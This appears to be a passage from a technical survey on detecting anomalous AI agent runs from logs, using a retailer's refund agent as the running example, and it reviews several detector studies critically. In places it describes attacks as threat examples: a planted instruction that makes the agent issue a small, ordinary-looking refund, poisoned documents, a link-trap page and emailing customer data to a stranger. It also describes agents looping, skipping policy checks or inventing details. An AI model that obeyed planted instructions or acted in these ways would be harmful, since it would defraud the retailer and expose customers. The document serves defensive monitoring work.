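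Foorthuis compared equal-width and equal-frequency bins on five simulated datasets and one set of real income records. Equal-width bins found all six types of single-case anomaly. In a dataset with three numerical columns and no categories, they found all three labelled anomalies, while equal-frequency bins found only one and mostly flagged cases from the middle of the data. With a single numerical column, equal-frequency bins can't find anything, because every bin has the same count.

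The result was different for mixed-variable anomalies. In a set of 7,024 cases with many isolated values, most of the top 50 from equal-width bins were isolated cases, whereas most of the top five from equal-frequency bins were mixed-variable anomalies. Foorthuis therefore recommends equal-width bins to analysts who don't know what they are looking for, and equal-frequency bins to those who want deviations among ordinary cases. The retailer could run both methods and keep the lists separate.

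The idea is still in use. *TaskBridge* (2026), a detector for tables, replaces each number with a marker for its quantile, which is similar to equal-frequency binning, and leaves categories unchanged.

Counting combinations becomes less useful as columns are added. Five numerical columns with ten bins each have 100,000 possible combinations, ten times the number of runs in the log. Many ordinary runs would then have unique combinations. Foorthuis acknowledges this weakness and suggests running SECODA on random subsets of the columns.

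### Comparing a run with others of its kind

King, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, explain why a separate baseline for each task makes detection sharper. For a number *Y*, such as seconds, and a context *C*, such as the task, the total variance has two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *C*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *C*])

The first part is the average variation within tasks, and the second is the variation between task averages. A detector with one baseline for all runs has to allow for both. In the example log, the total variance of the seconds column is 100, and about 61 of that comes from differences between tasks. The average run takes 15.3 seconds, so a 26-second run is 1.1 standard deviations above the average. If lookups have a standard deviation of three seconds, the same run is 5.7 standard deviations above the average lookup.

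King and colleagues also let the threshold differ between contexts, and choose the context column automatically by comparing how well models trained on each candidate fit a small validation set. In their tests on eight datasets, detectors that used a context consistently beat those that did not. They focus on one context column at a time to keep the groups large enough. The choice of context column also matters for the retailer. If it used the hour, the odd lookup would still look ordinary, because there are refunds at every hour.

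A single model can also serve all contexts. The detector that Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-CAD*, propose mixes a run's numbers *b* with random noise *z*. It trains a neural network *f* to predict the difference between them from the mixture and the context *c*:

*x* = (1 − *t*)*z* + *tb*

error = |*f*(*x*, *c*, *t*) − (*b* − *z*)|

The random value *t*, between 0 and 1, sets the share of real data in the mixture. Numbers that suit their context tend to be easier to predict, so the error is smaller. Given "lookup" as the context, the network would predict fewer steps and seconds than the odd run has. Flow-CAD averages the errors over 256 mixtures for each run. It scales and caps each column's error so that no single column dominates the score, and it reports how much each column contributed.

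In tests on 20 tables, Flow-CAD ranked best of 14 detectors, with an average rank of 1.9 on a measure that combines precision and recall. QCAD, an older context-aware detector, had an average rank of 2.3, and the best of the nine general detectors had 6.35. However, the researchers created the anomalies artificially, by picking rows at random and shifting every number outside the context columns by 10% to 50% of its column's range. Real deviations may affect only one column. The tests also used a predefined split between context columns and other columns, and the other columns had to be numerical.

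Predicting every column from the rest avoids having to choose a context. *RFOD* (2025) does this with random forests, which combine many decision trees and can handle both categories and numbers. Suppose 1,300 runs in the example log take about four steps and 26 seconds, and only one of them is a lookup. A forest that predicts the task from the numbers would give "lookup" a probability of about 1 in 1,300, which makes the run very surprising. A forest that predicts the seconds might not flag it, because four steps usually take about 26 seconds.

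Averaging prediction errors over columns can hide a deviation in one of them. *MacrOData* (2026) describes a detector that averages over up to 100 columns, so one surprising column has little effect. The retailer should also look at the largest error in each run. Lu and colleagues divide each squared error by the variance they expect in that situation. Lookups vary less than refunds, so an error of 17 seconds counts for more in a lookup.

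Predictions can also explain an alert. *Explainable outlier detection through decision tree conditioning* (2020) presents OutlierTree, which searches for conditions under which a value looks odd and reports them with the usual range. For the retailer, an alert might show that the run took 26 seconds although 99.9% of lookups take less than 20, which a reviewer can check much faster than a distance of 2.33.

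### Deviations among the most normal cases

The odd lookup is also a high-density anomaly, a deviant case that lies among the most normal cases in the data. Its numbers alone would place it in the middle of a large group of refunds. *Algorithmic Frameworks for the Detection of High-Density Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) describes which types of anomaly can have this property. Foorthuis usually assesses density using the numerical columns and uses all columns to decide whether a case is anomalous.

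| Types | Can they be high-density anomalies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I, III and IV | No | The numbers themselves are isolated |
| II and V | Sometimes | A rare category or combination can occur with common or uncommon numbers |
| VI | Yes, though the surroundings may be only moderately dense | The category is odd for numbers that many other cases share |
| VII, VIII and IX | Left open | These are groups, and the study covers single cases |

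For example, if the retailer's agent called a tool it had never called before during an otherwise typical refund, the run would be a Type II anomaly in a dense region. If the agent made the same call in a 400-step run, the run would be a Type III anomaly and isolated.

High-density anomalies are worth looking for mainly because fraudsters try to keep their actions as close as possible to legitimate ones. Foorthuis notes that tax returns with many unusual values are often considered less risky than those with only one or two. Similarly, an unusual bank transfer may be more suspicious if the amount is common. An attacker who plants an instruction in a document that the retailer's agent reads might ask for a $30 refund during business hours rather than a $3,000 refund at night. The amount, duration and hour would be ordinary, and only the combination of a refund with a lookup would be odd.

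This argument applies to someone who knows what is normal and has a reason to hide. When a faulty tool sends the agent into a loop, no one is trying to hide it, and the runs may be very long. Honest mistakes, such as a wrongly recorded task, can also produce high-density anomalies, and Foorthuis lists data quality checks as another reason to look for them.

### Filtering out the isolated cases

Ordinary detectors can find high-density anomalies, but they usually rank isolated cases higher, so someone reviewing a large log might run out of time before reaching the high-density ones. One solution is to set the isolated cases aside first. *Outlier detection for mixed-type data* (2023) first flags cases that are unusual in their numbers or in their categories, then looks for odd combinations of the two by predicting a category from the related numbers.

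Foorthuis's Iterative Partial Push (IPP) does the filtering with any general detector that considers the columns together:

1. Run the detector on all columns and rank the runs from most to least anomalous.
2. Run it again on the numerical columns only. The runs at the top of this second ranking are isolated in their numbers.
3. Take the top 1% of the first ranking and remove the runs that are also near the top of the second. The remaining runs are the strongest candidates for high-density anomalies.
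4. Repeat with the top 2%, the top 3% and so on, placing newly found candidates below the earlier ones. Put the isolated runs at the end of the list.

If the data are widely scattered, IPP checks the most anomalous runs against a larger percentage of the most isolated ones. With an extra margin of five percentage points, the first round on the example log would check the 100 most anomalous runs against the 600 most isolated. The run for the customer with 40 returns is near the top of both rankings, so IPP removes it. The odd lookup stays because its numbers are among the most common in the log.

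However, the odd lookup has to rank high on all columns before IPP can pick it out. If the retailer uses the fourth coding in the earlier table, the lookup is in the top 200 and becomes a candidate by the second round. With plain one-hot coding, it would appear later, behind runs that may be only slightly unusual. IPP also inherits masking from its detector, so if the detector gives sixty similar lookups low scores, the filter cannot recover them.

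Foorthuis also tried a simpler method that scores each case on how anomalous it is (*a*) and how dense its surroundings are (*d*), then takes the harmonic mean, 2*ad*/(*a* + *d*). The result is high only if both scores are high. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.9, while 1 and 0.1 give 0.18. Some versions give density less weight.

### How well the filter worked in tests

In 2020, Foorthuis tested IPP on four simulated datasets with planted high-density anomalies. The table shows how many of the planted anomalies were among the cases the reviewer read from the top of each list. The reviewer read about as many cases as there were planted anomalies, except where the table gives another number. IPP used nearest neighbours as one of its detectors.

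| Dataset | Cases | Columns | Planted | IPP with nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours alone | Standard SECODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleuf | 25,853 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 in the top 40 | 0 in the top 40 |
| NoisyHelix | 9,665 | 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiset4D | 7,853 | 4 | 22 | 22 | 2 | Not given |
| Multiset5D | 70,767 | 5 | 40 | 39 | 10 | 8 |

AUROC would have hidden most of these differences. On NoisyHelix, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.985 even though none of its 15 top-ranked cases was a planted anomaly. A reviewer would have had to read 795 cases to find all 15 planted anomalies.

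The alternatives to IPP were less reliable. One version of the harmonic mean found three of the six Gleuf anomalies in its top six and five in its top ten, but only about three of the 40 in Multiset5D. SECODA with equal-frequency bins found 19 of those 40. IPP's performance also depended on the detector used within it. On NoisyHelix, its AUROC was 1.00 with nearest neighbours or SECODA but 0.82 with LOF, which was poor at recognising the scattered cases that IPP needed to filter out.

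These results show that IPP does what Foorthuis designed it to do, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on real data. Foorthuis planted the anomalies by hand as clear examples of the kind IPP looks for, and corrected two labels after IPP ranked those two cases low. The tests also counted isolated cases as noise, so the ordinary detectors were marked down for finding the anomalies they are meant to find. An operator who also wants to detect 400-step runs would rate them higher.

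The small number of columns is another limitation. When Foorthuis removed one of the three numerical columns from Gleuf, the first planted anomaly rose from 41st to 11th place in SECODA's ranking. Extra columns spread cases out, so more of them look isolated. An agent's log can have dozens of columns, so a run that is typical in steps and seconds may be far from other runs in token use or retries. The retailer would need to choose the columns that define "normal surroundings". Foorthuis allows this choice but did not test it.

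The only real dataset, 304,726 Dutch income records, had no labels. SECODA alone mainly flagged isolated records, and IPP with SECODA mainly flagged records in the dense centre. This confirms that the filter changes which records a reviewer sees, but it doesn't show that those records are errors or fraud. None of the test sets came from an AI agent. Foorthuis has published the code and the labelled datasets, listed on *SECODA resources for R*, so others can repeat the tests on those datasets and try the method on agent logs.

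For the retailer, a separate baseline for each task is the simpler place to start. It would find the odd lookup and raise an alert that a reviewer would understand. IPP is more useful if the log has many categories and nobody knows which ones should serve as context. The retailer should read IPP's results as an additional list, because IPP is designed to put the long and expensive runs at the bottom. The retailer also needs to know where to stop reading, because the cases in IPP's list may not become gradually more normal, as they do with an ordinary detector. Foorthuis found that perfectly normal cases can follow directly after the last high-density anomaly.

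## Detecting unusual sequences of steps

A run made up entirely of familiar steps can still be unusual because of their order. The retailer's agent may issue a refund before checking the returns policy, skip the check, stop before replying to the customer, or repeat one call many times.

Agents often have good reasons to repeat a step, so a detector needs a careful definition of looping. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as looping only if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received the same result, so that the step adds no new information. A second search for an order doesn't count if it returns a different order. The run with 60 identical refunds might not count either, because the payment system may return a new confirmation number each time. To catch this loop, the retailer would have to ignore those numbers when comparing results.

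### A state machine built from past runs

A finite-state machine is a set of states with permitted moves between them. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build one from an agent's log without labels. They first reduce each message or tool call to an activity, such as "check policy". The machine has a starting state and one state per activity, so its current state shows only which activity came last. A move is permitted if it occurred in past runs, but moves that occurred only once are dropped unless the state has no other exit.

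Suppose 3,000 earlier refund runs contain the following moves. Each row shows what the agent did after a given step.

| After | Find order | Check policy | Issue refund | Reply | Run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find order | 100 | 2,990 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Check policy | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 590 | 0 |
| Issue refund | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

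The counts also provide a probability for each move. If *C*(*q*, *a*) is the number of times activity *a* followed state *q*, and there are *m* activities, then

*P*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + 1) / (total moves from *q* to any activity + *m*)

surprise = −log₂ *P*(*a* | *q*)

Adding 1 to each count keeps unseen moves from having a probability of zero. With four activities, a policy check after an order search has a probability of 2,991/3,104 and a surprise of 0.05 bits. A refund straight after the search has a probability of 1/3,104 and a surprise of 11.6 bits. The table below gives the scores for six runs.

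| Run | Rejected moves | Repeated steps | Last step | Length | Average surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 0 | 0 | Reply | 4 | 0.10 |
| Refund before policy check | 2 | 0 | Reply | 4 | 6.30 |
| Policy check left out | 1 | 0 | Reply | 3 | 3.87 |
| Refund promised but never issued | 0 | 0 | Reply | 3 | 0.80 |
| No reply after the refund | 0 | 0 | Issue refund | 3 | 0.12 |
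| Same refund 60 times | 0 | 59 | Reply | 63 | 6.42 |

Rejected moves reveal the early refund and the missing policy check, but not the other three faults. The run without a reply contains only common moves, but it can be detected by its ending, since all 3,000 past runs ended with a reply. The machine accepts repeated refunds because the log contains 20 of them, perhaps retries after an error. But the run with 60 refunds is far too long, and it spends 95% of its steps in one state, compared with 25% for an ordinary refund. The promised refund is the hardest to detect because, without the refund call, the run has the same steps as a declined request.

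Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered real runs from seven datasets. Their machines rejected 90% to 100% of runs with an extra step and 93% to 100% of runs with two neighbouring steps swapped. They rejected 61% to 98% of runs with one step deleted, depending on the dataset. Cutting off the end of a run had no effect, because a machine of this kind that accepts a whole run also accepts its beginning.

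Bad runs in the log are another weakness, because a faulty move that occurs just twice becomes permitted. However, the machines are small enough for a person to check. Across twelve public datasets they had 7 to 43 states, and the machine for a large set of coding runs had about 50 moves. The retailer could read a list of that many moves in a few minutes and remove any that should never happen.

### Why the same score did worse on a second dataset

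A run can include rejected moves and still succeed. Cho and colleagues found that the share of steps a machine accepted separated failed runs from successful ones no better than guessing (AUROC about 0.50). They therefore combined five measures into one anomaly score: rejected moves, unusual time in states, odd endings, excess cycles and unusual length.

They tested this composite on 2,000 coding runs from SWE-agent and 500 from SWE-smith, using the recorded outcomes to check whether failed runs scored higher. The table gives the AUROC for the composite and four of its parts.

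| Measure | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected moves | 0.563 | 0.406 |
| Time in states | 0.707 | 0.605 |
| Ending | 0.711 | 0.429 |
| Excess cycles | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| Composite | 0.747 | 0.653 |
| Precision in the top ten (not AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Most of the fall in precision from 1.00 to 0.20 comes from how common failures were in each dataset. About 84% of the SWE-agent runs failed, so ten runs picked at random would include eight or nine failures on average, and all ten would be failures about 18% of the time. In SWE-smith, 123 of 500 runs failed, so ten random runs would include two or three failures on average, and the composite's top ten included two. The composite therefore did slightly better than random selection on SWE-agent and no better on SWE-smith, though ten runs are too few to conclude much more.

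AUROC doesn't depend on the failure rate, so the failure rate doesn't explain its fall. On SWE-smith, two of the measures had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to rank successful runs as more anomalous than failed ones. They probably lowered the composite's AUROC, since excess cycles alone did better than the composite.

The SWE-smith failures also seem to have been less distinctive. When Cho and colleagues sorted the failed SWE-agent runs into two groups, 44% were stuck in editing loops, and half of these ended there without submitting a solution. The same procedure put 99.2% of the failed SWE-smith runs into a single group, which they labelled "normal". The SWE-smith machine also had only 10 states, compared with 25 for SWE-agent, so it had fewer ways to tell runs apart. Cho and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, and SWE-smith is also smaller and synthetic.

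Neither dataset resembles the retailer's log, where 0.5% of runs are bad. A simple monitor that checked for cycles in SWE-agent runs reached an F1 score of 0.904 using the first 32% of a run on average, but the failure rate was so high that flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The paper's headline AUROC for predicting failure, 0.941, comes from a classifier trained on labelled outcomes, so it isn't evidence for label-free detection.

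### Rebuilding a run with an autoencoder

A state machine needs someone to define the activities. A sequence autoencoder can work from embeddings of the steps. It reads them in order, compresses the run into one list of numbers, and tries to rebuild every step from that list. If *x*ₜ is the embedding of step *t* and *x̂*ₜ is the rebuilt version, the score for a run of *n* steps is

error = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ‖²

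A network trained on ordinary runs should rebuild similar runs well and unfamiliar sequences badly.

Trajectory Guard, the detector that Advani built to check agents' plans, adds a comparison between the plan and the task. During training, it pulls each task towards its own plan and pushes it away from the plans for other tasks:

loss = max(0, *d*(task, own plan) − *d*(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5 × error

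Here *d* is the distance between the compressed versions. This trains the network to detect a well-formed plan for the wrong task, which rebuilding alone could miss.

Trajectory Guard reached an F1 score of 0.92 on the altered plans, while the three standard detectors with averaged embeddings scored at most 0.69. The isolation forest had a precision of 0.43 and the one-class support vector machine 0.45. Since 46% of all the plans were anomalous, a plan flagged by either detector was no more likely to be anomalous than one picked at random. The best of the three, a variational autoencoder, had a precision of 0.86 but missed 43% of the anomalies.

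The order of steps may explain less of this improvement than one would expect from the network's design. On a balanced validation set, the network scored 0.75 when trained only to rebuild plans and 0.82 when trained only to match them to tasks. Flagging every plan would score 0.67 there, so training only to rebuild plans did only modestly better.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 valid plans and no failures, but used a validation set with labelled anomalies to choose the model, set the alert threshold and decide when to stop training. The method is therefore label-free only in its training data. The same language model generated the anomalies in the validation and test sets in the same way. An operator without labelled anomalies would have to set the threshold differently and should expect a lower F1 score.

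Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of failures in systems with several agents. These anomalies came from outside the training process, but neither set included normal runs, so the results don't measure false alarms. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more. Advani attributes the drop to 128 numbers being too few to summarise a long plan.

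### Which failures change the sequence

Solomon and colleagues ran a more detailed test, reporting results for different kinds of failure. Their detector, LumiMAS, has one autoencoder for execution data, another for text, and a third that combines the compressed results. They compared these autoencoders with LogBERT, a neural network that learns the usual order of events in a log. Each test set contained 100 normal and 100 anomalous runs, so flagging every run would again give an F1 score of 0.67. The table gives F1 scores for agents using GPT-4o mini.

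| Failure | Execution data | Text | Combined | LogBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Biased answers | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Web page that keeps the agent following links | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned documents in the agent's database | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

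All four detectors did best on the attack that trapped an agent in a series of links. This attack repeats steps and makes the run longer, so a detector that uses only the order of events can find it. LogBERT's accuracy was about 51% for hallucination and bias, barely better than chance. A false or biased answer can come from the same series of calls as a good one. A language-model judge that read the text had an F1 score of 0.91 on bias.

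Combining the two sources of data did not always help. On poisoned documents, the combined detector flagged 65% of normal runs and 61% of anomalous ones, so it was worse than guessing. Averaged over all the tests, it caught 77% of anomalous runs and raised false alarms on 27% of normal ones. At those rates, the retailer would get about 2,660 false alerts a week and 38 real ones. A language model that reviewed the alerts cut the false alarm rate by roughly 60% on average, which would still leave more than 1,000 false alerts a week.

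LumiMAS also uses some labels. Its autoencoders learned from normal runs, but Solomon and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on a labelled validation set in which half the runs were anomalies. A real log with few bad runs would need a much higher threshold.

### Predicting the next step

An autoencoder that scores whole runs can't produce a score until the run ends. *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MASC, which scores each step as soon as an agent has produced it. MASC predicts the next step's embedding from the task and the earlier steps, then measures how far the actual step's embedding is from the prediction. The retailer could use this to stop a strange refund decision before the next agent sends the money.

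Earlier steps matter because a faulty step often looks normal by itself. In one part of Who&When, the average embedding of faulty steps was only 0.25 units from the average of normal steps, while the normal steps were typically 1.45 units apart. But early errors leave little history to use, so MASC also learns a prototype *p*, a kind of average normal step:

*s*(*t*) = *α*‖*x̂*ₜ − *x*ₜ‖² + *β*(1 − cos(*x̂*ₜ, *p*))

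Here *x̂*ₜ is the predicted embedding, and *α* and *β* are weights. The second term compares the prototype with the prediction, not with the actual step, so two different steps after the same history would get the same value for it. The term can't help tell those steps apart, but it may still help steady the predictions during training.

On the two parts of Who&When, MASC had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.76 for separating faulty steps from normal ones, without access to the correct answers. The best comparison detectors, trained on labelled steps, reached 0.73 and 0.67. MASC was much less reliable at identifying the exact step that went wrong, with an accuracy of about 21%. It might be good enough for choosing which steps to review, but a flagged step may not be the one that caused the failure.

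It is unclear whether the experiment fully avoided using labels. Shen and colleagues write that they trained MASC only on normal runs, using 20% of the data, but every run in Who&When is a failure. Either the training data contained faulty steps, or someone used the labels to leave them out. The training set also had fewer than 40 runs.

### Calls as a graph

A single list of steps doesn't show which agent called which tool. A graph can show this with agents and tools as nodes and an edge for each kind of call, labelled with how often it occurred. Rare edges get high scores, as rare moves do in a state machine. Suppose the retailer had separate agents for lookups and refunds, and the lookup agent had called the refund tool in two of 10,000 past runs. If the same call appeared in a new run, its edge would have a surprise of about 12 bits, even though the refund tool is in constant use.

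Edges can also show where data from one call may have been used in another. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) connects two calls if they are consecutive or if text from the first result appears in the arguments of the second. If the retailer's agent looked up a customer's details and later emailed them to a stranger, the graph could connect those two calls even with ten others in between. The method looks for exact matches of text near the start of a result, so it would miss this connection if the agent reworded the details. The study passes its graphs to a classifier trained on labelled attacks, but building the graphs requires no labels. It also may not require access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. *TraceAegis*, for example, collects the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls at the network gateway.

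A simple graph-based rule for finding loops worked poorly in an experiment with a stock market application. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,575 runs, of which 57 contained a bad cycle, meaning repetition without progress. Their first rule flagged a run if the count for any edge in its graph was more than 1.4 standard deviations above the mean for that run's edges. It caught 25 of the 57 and raised 525 false alarms.

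Part of the problem may be that the rule compares an edge only with other edges in the same run. In the run with 60 refunds, the agent calls three tools 1, 1 and 60 times. The mean is 20.7 and the standard deviation 27.8, so the threshold of 1.4 standard deviations above the mean is 59.6, and the rule only just flags the run. With a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, it could never flag a run with three edges, however many refunds the agent made. George and colleagues instead attribute the false alarms to repeated calls, which are also common in healthy runs.

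They also tested three other methods.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent edges in the graph | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Repeated sequences of steps | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar outputs from related steps | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Repeated sequences, confirmed by similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Similar outputs alone were a poor sign because the price histories of two companies can look almost identical as text. The combination worked better because it required the agent to repeat itself and get much the same result, which is close to the definition in *DeLoop*. However, the F1 score of 0.72 is an optimistic estimate for a new agent, because George and colleagues report each method at the settings that performed best on these labelled runs and tested only one application.

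Features of more elaborate graphs can also mostly reflect the length of a run. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) drew edges from each step to the earlier steps whose data it had used, and tested whether features of these graphs helped to predict failure in six collections of runs. The features improved on simple counts of steps, calls, decisions and agents in three collections. But when Zhao rewired the edges to point to different earlier steps, keeping the number of edges per step the same, the rewired graphs predicted failure about as well as the real ones. These were supervised tests with one set of features, so other uses of graphs may do better. The results still suggest an easy check for label-free detectors, which is whether a graph-based ranking of runs differs much from a ranking by number of steps.

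A run can also fail when it has the right steps in the right order. In Zhao's example, a booking agent reads a price, reserves a room and confirms the reservation after the price has changed. Finding such failures usually means comparing the run's content with that of other runs.

### Applying a detector to another agent

A state machine can still work after a change of model if the tools and tasks stay the same. Cho and colleagues built machines from customer service runs by four models, and each machine accepted virtually every step by each model. When they built a machine from one model's runs and applied it to another's, it still accepted at least 96% of steps on average. The permitted steps therefore seem to depend more on the system around the model than on the model itself. Signs of failure transferred less well between models. Classifiers trained on one model's labelled runs had an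 average AUROC of 0.88 on that model and 0.79 on the others.

The machines were not useful for kinds of work other than the one they were built from. When the researchers replayed runs from one dataset through a machine built from another, it accepted at most 51% of the steps. The retailer would therefore have to build a new machine if it added tools or gave the agent a new job, just as LumiMAS needed refitting after its trip planner gained a weather tool.

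It is harder to notice when the same feature indicates failure in one set of runs and success in another. Failed SWE-agent runs contained 55 loops on average and successful ones 25. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs had more loops than failed ones (9.9 compared with 6.4), probably because exploring more pages helped. Ranking the WebArena runs by number of loops to detect failures would give an AUROC of 0.29. Zhao found a similar reversal for run size. When a model learned to predict failure from size on five collections and was tested on the sixth, it did worse than guessing for two of the six held-out collections.

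An operator can refit a detector to its own runs without labels, but someone still has to read a sample of the long or repetitive runs to find out whether they are bad.

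## Comparing runs with trusted runs or with another group of runs

Loops were a sign of failure in one set of runs and of success in another, so a count of loops is hard to interpret without a comparison. The retailer could measure how much each run differs from runs it knows went well. It could also compare two groups of runs, such as runs from an old model and a new one, and look for behaviour that is much more common in one group.

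### Failures that raise no error

A silent failure is a run in which the agent misses its goal without crashing or returning an error code. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used trusted runs to build a detector for such failures. In one of their examples, an airline agent looked up a customer's details and then handed the customer over to a human colleague without making the required change to the booking. All four steps of the run were polite and free of tool errors.

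In most failures in their data, the agent gave up early. Such runs contain few loops for a loop detector to find. When Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt the cycle detector of George and colleagues, the part that counts repeated calls found any repetition in only 27% of failed runs and in 14% of successful ones.

### Scoring a run by its distance from trusted runs

The detector's main signal is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It reads them at one point in each step, the last token of the prompt before the agent acts, and only from the model's final layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this gives 4,096 numbers per step. The detector calculates the mean *μ*ⱼ and standard deviation *σ*ⱼ of each number over the steps of the trusted runs. It then scores step *t* of a new run by its root-mean-square distance from those means:

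*z*ₜ = √( (1/*d*) Σ ((*h*ₜⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)/*σ*ⱼ)² )

Here *h*ₜⱼ is the *j*-th activation at step *t*, and *d* is the number of activations. If a model had only four activations, and their values at one step were 1, −1, 0.5 and 3 standard deviations from their means, the step would score √(11.25/4), or about 1.68. A typical trusted step scores about 1.

Because the formula averages over thousands of numbers, a single extreme one hardly matters. If one of the 4,096 activations were ten standard deviations from its mean and the rest were typical, the score would rise only from 1 to 1.01. The detector therefore responds to small shifts in many activations at once. This makes it suitable for silent failures, because Naagarajan and Streif looked for individual features that were active in failing steps but not in trusted ones, and found almost none. However, a reviewer gets a high score with no readable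 explanation for it.

A run's activation score is that of its most unusual step. The detector can add two other signals. One is whether any tool call returned an error. The other is how far an embedding of the agent's messages lies from the average embedding of trusted runs. It standardises each signal *s* on the trusted runs and adds the results with equal weight:

*D* = Σ (*s* − mean of *s*) / (standard deviation of *s*)

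Suppose trusted runs have an average activation score of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 20% of them contain a tool error, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4 for that feature. A new run that scores 1.3 gets 2 points for its activations. If it contains a tool error, it gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 more points. If its text is also one standard deviation further out than usual, it gets 1 more point, for a total of 5. The detector raises an alert if the run's total is higher than those of nearly all trusted runs.

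Equal weights are practical because finding better ones would require labelled failures. They also seem to perform almost as well as fitted weights. On a set of 165 runs, fitting the weights to labels raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862.

### How well it found failures

The main test used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, regardless of what the agent told the customer. Llama-3.1-8B completed 660 runs, and the 64 that succeeded served as the trusted runs. The researchers left each trusted run out of the reference when scoring it. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones.

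| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The first column is hard to interpret on its own because the agent failed in 442 of 460 retail runs but in only 154 of 200 airline runs. Ranking every retail run above every airline run would give an AUROC of about 0.73 without using any information about what the agent did, which is higher than the AUROC for the number of steps. The activations did about equally well within each domain, so the difference in failure rates can't explain their result. But the retail figures are based on only 18 successful runs.

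Counting steps is far simpler than reading activations and worked nearly as well for the airline, but it did much worse for the shop. The activations were also partly picking up run length, since their AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679 when the researchers controlled for transcript length.

The judge was Mistral-Small-24B, another open model, which read each transcript and decided whether the run had failed. It called 99% of the runs failures, so the researchers ranked the runs by the probability it gave to that answer. The ranking was no better than guessing. Naagarajan and Streif point out that some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end in the same polite hand-over as a failed one. They tested one judge with one prompt. A judge with access to the database and the task's requirements would have more evidence but would cost more to run.

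Many failures can be detected from tool errors. To test the detector without them, the researchers pooled several sets of runs and kept only those with no tool error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. The AUROC was 0.624 for activations (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720) and 0.582 for text embeddings, with an interval that included 0.5, the chance level. Activations are therefore only a weak guide to the failures that an operator is least likely to notice by other means. The researchers expect an AUROC of 0.813 from all three signals together, but that figure includes failures with tool errors.

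### A text detector that depended on the customer

The simulated customer was a language model, and replacing it changed the results even though the agent and its settings stayed the same. With GPT-4o as the customer, AUROC was 0.805 for text embeddings and 0.781 for activations. With Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, AUROC fell to 0.547 for text embeddings and rose to 0.810 for activations.

The text detector embeds only the agent's own messages, so the new customer must have affected it by changing how the agent replied. The two sets of runs contained only 21 and 13 successes, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the text detector also scored low in the main test, which had 64. Mixing the two domains may also have lowered the score, since the text detector still reached 0.745 on airline runs alone with the open model as the customer.

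A text detector that works on simulated conversations may therefore not work as well on real ones. The retailer might get good results with a polite simulated customer but poor ones with real customers, who write in fragments or paste in whole emails.

The text signal is still worth keeping because it catches some failures that activations miss. Of the 165 runs, 144 had failed. At a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms, both signals caught 62 of the failures, activations alone caught 18, text alone 28, and neither caught 36. Activations were better at catching well-formed tool calls with invented details, such as an exchange for order number #W0000000. Text was better at catching runs in which the agent handed the customer over in its first step, which left few activations to measure.

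### What the detector needs

Detection worsened only slightly with fewer trusted runs. The AUROC for activations was 0.842 with 21 trusted runs, still above 0.80 with five, and 0.803 with three. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers scored trusted runs against a reference that could include them.

Including failed runs among the trusted ones also did little harm to the activation signal. When failures made up 30% of the reference, the AUROC for activations was 0.849, while the AUROC for text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so failed runs barely shift the average activations. The text signal uses one embedding for the whole run, so each failed run adds its unusual wording to the reference. The activation signal is robust because it compares steps with an average, so a nearest-neighbour detector would not have the same robustness.

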